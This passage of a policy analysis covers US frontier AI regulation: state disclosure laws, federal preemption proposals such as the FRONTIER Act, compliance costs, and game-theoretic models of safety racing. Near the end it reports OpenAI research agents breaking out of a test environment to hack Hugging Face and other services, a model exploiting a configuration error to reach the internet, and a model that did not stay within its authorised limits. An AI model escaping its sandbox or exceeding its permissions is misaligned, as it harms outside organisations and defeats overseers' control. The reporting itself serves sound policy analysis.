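Disclosure duties are a better answer because they don't have to specify a test. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own tests and can replace them when they go out of date. Ball also says frontier governance should encourage publishing information about evaluations and risks. But developers can choose tests that make them look good, a problem that outside testing would help with. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's shows how much the choice of tests can matter.

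The timing argument is stronger against detailed technical requirements, such as the EU's high-risk rules, which were due to start before companies had standards to follow.

### The cost of delay

People hurt by a dangerous product can complain, but people who die because a useful product came out two years late usually never learn that the delay was the cause. Regulators therefore get blamed much more for approving bad products than for delaying good ones, which could make them too cautious. AI might speed up medical research, so too much caution about AI could also delay treatments that would save lives.

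The best-known evidence comes from medicines. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the US, Congress amended American drug law in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the amendments required them to show that it worked too. The amendments also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object in time.

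In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. Projected forward, this gave about 41 drugs a year with new active ingredients, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16. Peltzman attributed the difference to the amendments. He then used drug sales to compare what patients saved by avoiding ineffective drugs with what they lost by missing good ones. He found that the losses were larger, and put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

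Later economists questioned how much of the fall the amendments had caused. The number of new drugs had started to drop before 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the US with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law was making drugs harder to discover, but the law still seems to explain a good part of the American decline.

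Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also open to question. He counted new drugs without weighting them by medical importance, so a minor variation on an existing drug counted as much as a cure. His method relied on doctors and patients learning from experience which drugs worked, but this is hard when many people recover without the drug. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins criticised his analysis in a 1975 comment. When the FDA reviewed products it had approved before 1962, it eventually judged about three in ten of them ineffective.

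Despite these criticisms, the study is a good warning about systems in which nothing can be sold until a regulator approves it. No US state requires a frontier model to be approved before its release. Peltzman's findings would be more relevant if Congress created a licensing system.

A month's delay in licensing an AI model would probably do less harm than a month's delay in approving a drug. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment may have nothing else to take, while a scientist waiting for a new model can use the previous one. The delay withholds only the new model's improvement over the old one, though it affects every use of the new model at once. Most of a bad drug's harm falls on the people who take it, so their willingness to pay is some evidence of its value. Willingness to pay isn't similar evidence for an AI model that helps someone attack strangers, because the harm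 falls on the strangers.

### Compliance costs and incumbents

The last argument is that smaller companies may struggle to afford compliance. Writing a safety framework and paying auditors costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If it costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to the companies that already dominate it and remove competition that might have produced safer products. Dickinson adds that large companies are well placed to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and some critics accuse safety advocates of wanting this outcome.

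The revenue threshold in the state laws is a good answer to most of this. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a safety framework, and for them the same $2 million would be less than 0.4 percent of revenue. If anything, the rule favours smaller rivals, who avoid the cost.

The revenue test is important because a computing threshold alone gives smaller companies less protection. Ball points out that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller companies that may be unable to comply. The revenue test does leave a gap for well-funded start-ups with little revenue, but legislators could narrow it by counting training spending as well as revenue.

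The thresholds also miss foreign competitors. Epoch AI's estimates for three leading Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max, range from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If these estimates are right, even the largest used less than a sixth of the computing power needed to fall under SB 53. An American developer could reasonably complain that it has to publish a framework while a Chinese rival offering one of these models in California doesn't. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but it would also cover more small American companies unless the revenue test stayed.

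Ball would regulate the company and all its models, instead of each model separately. This deals with the moving frontier, but his certification plan could again favor incumbents. A developer that could afford certification would get protection from some lawsuits, while a start-up that couldn't would still face them.

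## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could loosen the rules on AI companies by stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, which is called preemption. California, New York and Illinois have the only binding American safety rules written for frontier models, and a single federal clause could override them all. A federal bill could also replace them with stronger rules. The outcome depends on the wording, which changed a great deal between the first attempt in 2025 and the latest one in November 2026.

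### How federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and courts recognise three ways in which a federal law can override a state one:

- In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws must give way.
- In conflict preemption, a state law gives way because a company can't obey both laws, or because the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.
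- In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, even for rules that agree with the federal ones. The radiation safety of nuclear power plants is the usual example.

How much state law a federal law displaces also matters. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a ceiling makes the federal rule both the minimum and the maximum. A moratorium stops states from acting for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces theirs. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written two preemption bills, told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is just a moratorium, and that she wouldn't sign on to one.

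### One state law under three proposals

Suppose a state passes a law that requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year and lets the state's attorney general stop the release of a model she considers too dangerous. Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028, but no state has the power to stop a release.

The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". The state could have kept the imagined law on its books but could not have enforced either part, so a developer could have ignored it until 2035. The moratorium would not have replaced it with a federal audit or a federal power to stop a release.

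Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preempt the state's audit but includes a yearly audit of its own.

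Section 9(b) doesn't clearly cover the power to stop a release, which isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But the bill defines auditing to include any requirement to obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of release. If the attorney general had to accept the audit before a developer could release a model, a court would probably treat that requirement as an approval and strike it down. An emergency power unrelated to the audit would be more likely to survive.

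A developer could still challenge that emergency power under conflict preemption. Section 8 of the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the developer could argue that a state undermines this system when it stops a model the Secretary has allowed. The state would have a decent reply, because the bill makes the Secretary's power exclusive only against other federal officials, including the president.

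On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into a floor. State laws that protect the public more than the federal law would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The power to stop a release would probably survive, at least where the state could use it against a serious danger that wasn't yet imminent. The audit would survive if it were stricter than the federal one.

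| Proposal | State's yearly audit | State's power to stop a release | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), as introduced | Falls | May survive if separate from any approval | Yearly audit; Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |
| Trahan's floor (November 2026 outline) | Survives if stricter than the federal audit | Probably survives | The same, unless the revised text changes them |

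With a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, which can be difficult. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does, but from fewer companies. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or provision by provision. The full text, which Trahan hasn't released, may settle this.

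### How high the ceiling would be

A strict federal standard that states cannot exceed could be better for safety than three weak state laws, and the FRONTIER Act is in some respects stricter than the laws it would displace. It would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt, which none of the three state laws does. The fine for most violations would be up to $1 million per day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The bill would also cover more well-funded start-ups, because it defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, while the states' threshold is $500 million in revenue in a single year.

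The bill also has weaknesses, mostly because of its preemption clause. The clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with fewer. If a smaller company built an equally capable model with the same amount of computing, it would have no federal duties under the bill, and no state could make it report the model's catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

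Section 9 also sets no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Until then, the ceiling would work like a moratorium on those two duties. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

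The word "new" in section 9(b) could cause years of litigation, because the bill doesn't define it. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 aren't new, since they have applied since January 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws. But courts usually start with the text of a statute, and may give a summary from a sponsor's office little weight.

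### The attempts so far

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from that year's budget bill. By November, House Republican leaders were considering a second attempt through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). President Trump publicly supported the idea, writing in a post that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). This attempt also failed (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

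Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. These funds are for purposes other than building networks.

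Neither the task force nor the funding condition cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, and a state can keep its law if it accepts the loss of broadband money. The order could still discourage legislators from passing a law in the first place. A state considering a modest AI bill has to weigh its benefits against a lawsuit and a possible loss of funds, which may be harder for small or poor states than for California.

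The White House then asked Congress for a statute. Its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which has no legal force of its own, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and would have stopped states from regulating AI development. Three months later, Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, which combined preemption with federal duties. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models until December 2029. Trahan said the expiry date would force Congress to return to the law and check whether it was working.

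More than 200 state legislators asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Over seven weeks of revisions before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors narrowed the clause to its three areas and dropped the expiry date. The introduced version would therefore have displaced fewer state laws than the draft, but for longer.

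On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The proposal relies on conflict preemption because Congress has never expressly barred states from regulating AI.

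### Why neither a president nor the FTC can do this alone

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each of these moves. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that the U.S. president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC told the FTC in July that the commission couldn't preempt state law either.

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, so it can override a state law only if it uses a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him. Congress could have granted a power over state AI laws in July 2025, but 99 senators voted to remove the clause that would have done so. A court could take that vote as a sign that Congress did not want to displace state laws.

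EPIC's claim about the FTC needs qualification, because federal agencies do sometimes preempt state law through binding regulations that Congress has empowered them to issue. The FTC has proposed a policy statement, which is guidance to companies on how the commission interprets existing law and doesn't usually bind courts or states. Preemption by conflict also requires a federal rule that the state law conflicts with. The FTC could argue that a state law forcing a company to deceive its customers would conflict with the federal ban on deception. It is hard to see how this would apply to SB 53, which itself forbids false statements about compliance.

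No court appears to have ruled on either theory. The Colorado case came closest to a decision, but the state replaced its act before a court could rule, and the Justice Department's case relied on equal protection, not preemption. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

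### Utah's safety bill

A bill in Utah shows how the federal government can influence state law without preempting it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which closely resembled California's law. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies with popular chatbots that children were likely to use.

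On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which credits The Next Web. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. It then died in the Senate, and Fiefia withdrew it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

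Broadband Breakfast concludes, probably rightly, that the White House "helped stop" the bill. The letter went to a leader of the chamber where the bill failed, and calling a bill unfixable discourages the compromises that usually save one. But no legislator has publicly said that the letter changed their mind, and bills fail in state senates for many reasons. The evidence that there was federal pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it decided the outcome.

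The opposition doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. If Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced by then, most of HB 286 would be unenforceable, though Utah could keep the child protection plan because section 9 of the act exempts state laws that protect minors.

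### The cost of many rulebooks

Industry's main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules cost too much. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from companies adopting AI faster.

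More than 90 percent of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow the spread of AI and how much AI raises productivity. Federal taxes take around 17 percent of US economic output, so $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output. State laws would have to be holding back a great deal of business for that to be true.

The estimate is also for state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few laws concern frontier safety, and they require much the same documents from a handful of very large companies, so they can account for at most a tiny part of the $600 billion. Even if CCIA's figure is right, it has little bearing on whether Congress should preempt SB 53.

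CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a conference on 1 December. He said some state laws require a website to check its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. A company that faces both can't follow the stricter law in every state, so small companies might leave some states. This is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep laws on age verification for AI systems, so it would leave such conflicts in place.

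Frontier developers can usually follow the strictest state law everywhere. A company that meets New York's shorter deadline for incident reports can send the same report to California. Compliance would cost more if states set incompatible requirements, such as different test methods for the same risk, but so far they have mostly copied each other's laws.

State legislators say they acted because Congress didn't, and that having different state laws lets everyone see which approach works. Fiefia told the same conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a state that can't respond to a new danger for that long may respond too late. The June letter, which he signed, also warned that companies would use a preemption clause in court to challenge state measures well beyond its target. The vague wording of section 9(b) suggests this fear is reasonable.

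However, Fiefia also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle matters like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. A cyberattack using a model from California could do damage in Ohio, and one state has little reason to spend its own money protecting the other 49. The federal government also has access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack. These are good reasons to want a federal safety law, but they don't justify making states stop regulating before one exists, or barring states from adding to it. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way.

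### What happened when national banks escaped state lending laws

Mortgage lending provides some evidence on what companies do when a federal rule frees them from stricter state laws. North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending in 1999, and other states followed. These laws restricted high-cost mortgages and terms such as prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from most such laws, but state-regulated lenders still had to obey them.

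The OCC could do this without a new act of Congress because old banking statutes gave it authority over national banks. It also kept its own standard, which barred banks from making loans based mainly on the house's foreclosure value, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. The exemption therefore left national banks under a weak federal standard, whereas a moratorium would have blocked state rules without setting a federal one.

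Because the exemption covered only some lenders, economists could estimate its effect. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared national banks with other lenders, before and after the exemption, in states with and without predatory-lending laws. A housing boom that affected every lender wouldn't by itself create a gap between these groups. The paper found that after 2004, national banks in states with such laws increased their use of prepayment penalties relative to national banks elsewhere.

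The exemption also seems to have affected lenders it didn't cover. In counties where national banks had a large market share, their rivals started to use more of the risky terms that state law still allowed, such as deferred repayment of principal. They couldn't match the banks on prepayment penalties, so they apparently competed on these terms instead.

In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and colleagues compared defaults on loans from lenders that were exempt from the state laws and lenders that weren't, across states and over time, adjusting for differences between borrowers and loans. They found that some kinds of loan from the exempt banks became more likely to default in states with strong laws. This suggests that the state laws had been preventing some bad loans. It doesn't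 show that preemption caused the financial crisis, since many of the riskiest lenders weren't national banks and were never exempt.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. State lending laws restricted the product itself, while the state frontier laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. If those laws were preempted, the public would first lose information, and any effect on the safety of models would be less direct. Federal preemption would also exempt every AI developer from the state laws at once, so no regulated developers would have to compete with unregulated ones.

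Still, the banks used their freedom to do more of what the states had tried to restrict, so there is good reason to expect AI developers to drop at least some precautions that only a state law requires. The banking evidence is a strong argument against a moratorium on state laws or a weak federal standard that states may not exceed, but a much weaker one against a federal law stricter than California's.

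### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the larger AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

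Trahan may do that without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Besides the floor, her new version would expand incident reporting and add duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party would probably build on its own AI framework instead of her bipartisan deal.

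Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill setting minimum federal AI standards there without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and up to 290 representatives. He has asked for a national standard that burdens companies as little as possible, and a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place would give him very little of what he wants.

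Industry may not want a floor either, since it would leave companies with several sets of rules. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July version, even though that version was a ceiling. At the December conference, Fiefia said he wasn't confident Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler didn't expect one either. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. New York's and Illinois's laws are therefore likely to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court blocks them.

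## Commercial pressure to cut safety work

A developer loses sales when it delays a release for more testing, but it bears only part of the harm from an accident. Economists call the rest an externality, meaning harm that a decision does to people who had no say in it and get no compensation. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, its developer may lose some customers and perhaps a lawsuit, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm.

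An externality can make a company careless even if it has no competitors. Competition adds to the problem, because a careful company can lose business to a careless one.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are about to release rival models, and each must choose whether to finish its safety tests or skip them. The market is worth 100 (all numbers here are illustrative). The companies split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one skips, it launches sooner and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. A company has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident if it tests and a 10 percent chance if it skips. An accident causes harm of 400, of which the company responsible pays 40.

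If both test, each expects to earn 50 minus 1 percent of 40, which is 49.6. The other results follow in the same way.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 49.6, B gets 49.6 | A gets 29.6, B gets 66 |
| A skips | A gets 66, B gets 29.6 | A gets 46, B gets 46 |

A gains 16.4 by skipping testing, whether B tests (66 instead of 49.6) or skips (46 instead of 29.6). B is in the same position, so both skip and end up with 46 each, although they would each have had 49.6 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

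Outsiders lose much more. They bear 360 of the harm from each accident, so their expected loss is 7.2 if both companies test and 72 if neither does.

### Fines and liability

A fine deters skipping if its expected cost is more than 16.4. If a regulator catches half of all skipping, the fine has to be above 32.8. If it catches only a tenth, the fine has to be above 164, which is more than the whole market is worth. A regulator with enough inspectors can therefore deter skipping with much smaller fines.

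Actual fines for frontier developers are low by this standard. The EU's maximum is usually 3 percent of turnover. For a lone skipper with sales of 70, that would be 2.1, which wouldn't deter skipping even if detection were certain. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of California's maximum fine of $1 million about every eight minutes.

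Taking the product off the market would be a stronger penalty. If developers that skipped safety work lost all their sales when caught, a regulator would need to catch only about a third of them to deter the practice. The European Commission can ask for a withdrawal, but no American regulator has a similar power over frontier models.

Full liability also works in this game, and it doesn't require anyone to detect the skipping. If a company had to pay the full 400 after an accident, it would expect to pay 4 if it tested and 40 if it skipped. If both companies tested, each would get 46, while a company that skipped alone would get 30. Testing would be better by 16 whatever the rival did. Any payment above about 222, or 56 percent of the harm, would be enough to make testing the better choice.

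But liability deters a company only if it can pay the damages. If neither company had anything to lose except its share of the market, a company that skipped testing alone would expect 63 and one that tested alongside its rival would expect 49.5, so skipping would again be the better choice. Liability is therefore a good deterrent against accidents that a company can survive, but a poor one against catastrophes. Courts may soon have to consider how far liability extends, because advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

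### What the result depends on

Skipping testing raises a company's expected accident costs by only 3.6, so a company that skips alone profits if it gains more than 3.6 in sales. It gains 20 in the example, so skipping would still be profitable even if the sales estimate were much too high. But the gain could disappear if business customers insisted on tested models, or if testing made the product better. A reader made the second point about race models in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, arguing that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective at all. This is probably true of preventing a model from deleting its customers' files, but less true of preventing it from helping with biological weapons, because most customers would never notice that problem.

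The result also assumes that A's choice doesn't affect B's. If A expects B to copy it, A is choosing between 49.6 and 46, and should test. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, makes opponents more likely to race. It gives this as one reason why racing isn't in a racer's own interest.

Companies that compete over many releases have more reason to be careful. Suppose that if A skips testing once, B skips it in every later round. A gains 16.4 at first and then loses 3.6 a round, so it is worse off after five more rounds. But this threat deters A only if B can see whether A has tested and A expects to be in business that long.

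In this game, companies still gain by skipping tests even if one developer's accident could hurt them all. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about this kind of shared risk, describing "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If each accident also reduced the rival's payoff by 40, the companies would get 49.2 each if both tested and 42 each if both skipped, but each would still gain 16.4 by skipping, because neither can reduce the other's accident risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and finds that players race however large the shared catastrophe is.

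### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winning team with a safety level of 0.7 would have a 30 percent chance of causing one.

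A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The risk depends partly on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting safety.

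| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lower when there is less enmity between teams or when skill matters more (a higher µ). Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took chances with safety.

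Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. When every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of disaster. Learning about rivals' progress therefore raises the risk when skill matters a lot, as in the first two rows. It lowers the risk when skill and enmity are both low, as in the last row, probably because weak teams cut safety heavily when they can't see their rivals, while a team that can see it has a clear lead can be more careful.

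This is a reason to worry about public rankings that show every developer how close its rivals are, but it isn't a good argument against the state transparency laws, which mainly require companies to publish their precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Unlike in the two-company game, the team that causes a disaster in this model gets the worst possible result itself, yet it still cuts safety. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause might therefore not stop them from cutting safety if they care a great deal about winning. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several companies now sell frontier AI systems side by side and release new ones every few months. It helps explain how a race could become dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate the danger of the current one.

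### Two policies that allow for competitors

In its original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise.

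Anthropic's explanation is close to the logic of the game. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

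The game supports only part of this argument. A company that tests when its rivals don't loses sales, but it still reduces the expected number of accidents from 0.20 to 0.11. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the influence the company lost over research or its rivals would have prevented more harm than the pause does. This could be true, but companies have a commercial interest in believing it.

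The new policy was partly a retreat, but it also included published risk reports and outside reviews. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May. All this is good evidence that competition weakened a promise, but not that Anthropic skipped any particular test.

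In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

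The third condition would rule out most adjustments if OpenAI applied it strictly. In the game, a second company that skips because the first one did raises the expected number of accidents from 0.11 to 0.20. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, with a launch at stake. The clause shows that OpenAI expected this kind of pressure, but doesn't show that it gave in. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which would be more direct evidence of giving in, if accurate.

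### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

In 2026 OpenAI did slow down, at considerable cost. In May and June it had begun training several research models that it didn't intend to release. In July its agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, even though, according to OpenAI's account of the incident, it hadn't enabled internet access or communication between AI agents in many of the training environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't name the other four services.

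OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company said its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

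A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

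A company that cared only about launching first wouldn't have done these things, but most of the restraint came after an accident, and OpenAI's post suggests that its earlier precautions were inadequate. Before July, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor all training that involved tools. It expanded the monitoring only after its agents had attacked outside organisations.

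OpenAI says the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also found early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, which would have called for stronger safeguards even without the breach. The breach and the Astra finding came within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have slowed down without the breach.

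The two-company game can explain why a company pauses after an accident even if no one has become more public-spirited. The company learns that the danger is greater than it thought and that it may have to pay more. If A came to believe that skipping tests carried a 30 percent chance of an accident, and expected to pay 80 instead of 40, it would test even without a fine. Such incentives can correct mistakes that a company survives, but they are much less useful if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

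OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that incentives can work in advance, because the company acted on test results before the public had the model. But it did so two months after the breach, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so in this case the safety problem was also a product flaw. The decision is weaker evidence that incentives work for dangers that affect only people who aren't customers.

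An older example comes from Amodei, who told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it wasn't sure the model was safe. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but it suggests that a developer can put safety first without an accident to prompt it. The example also shows what a company risks by waiting, since OpenAI launched first and ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot.

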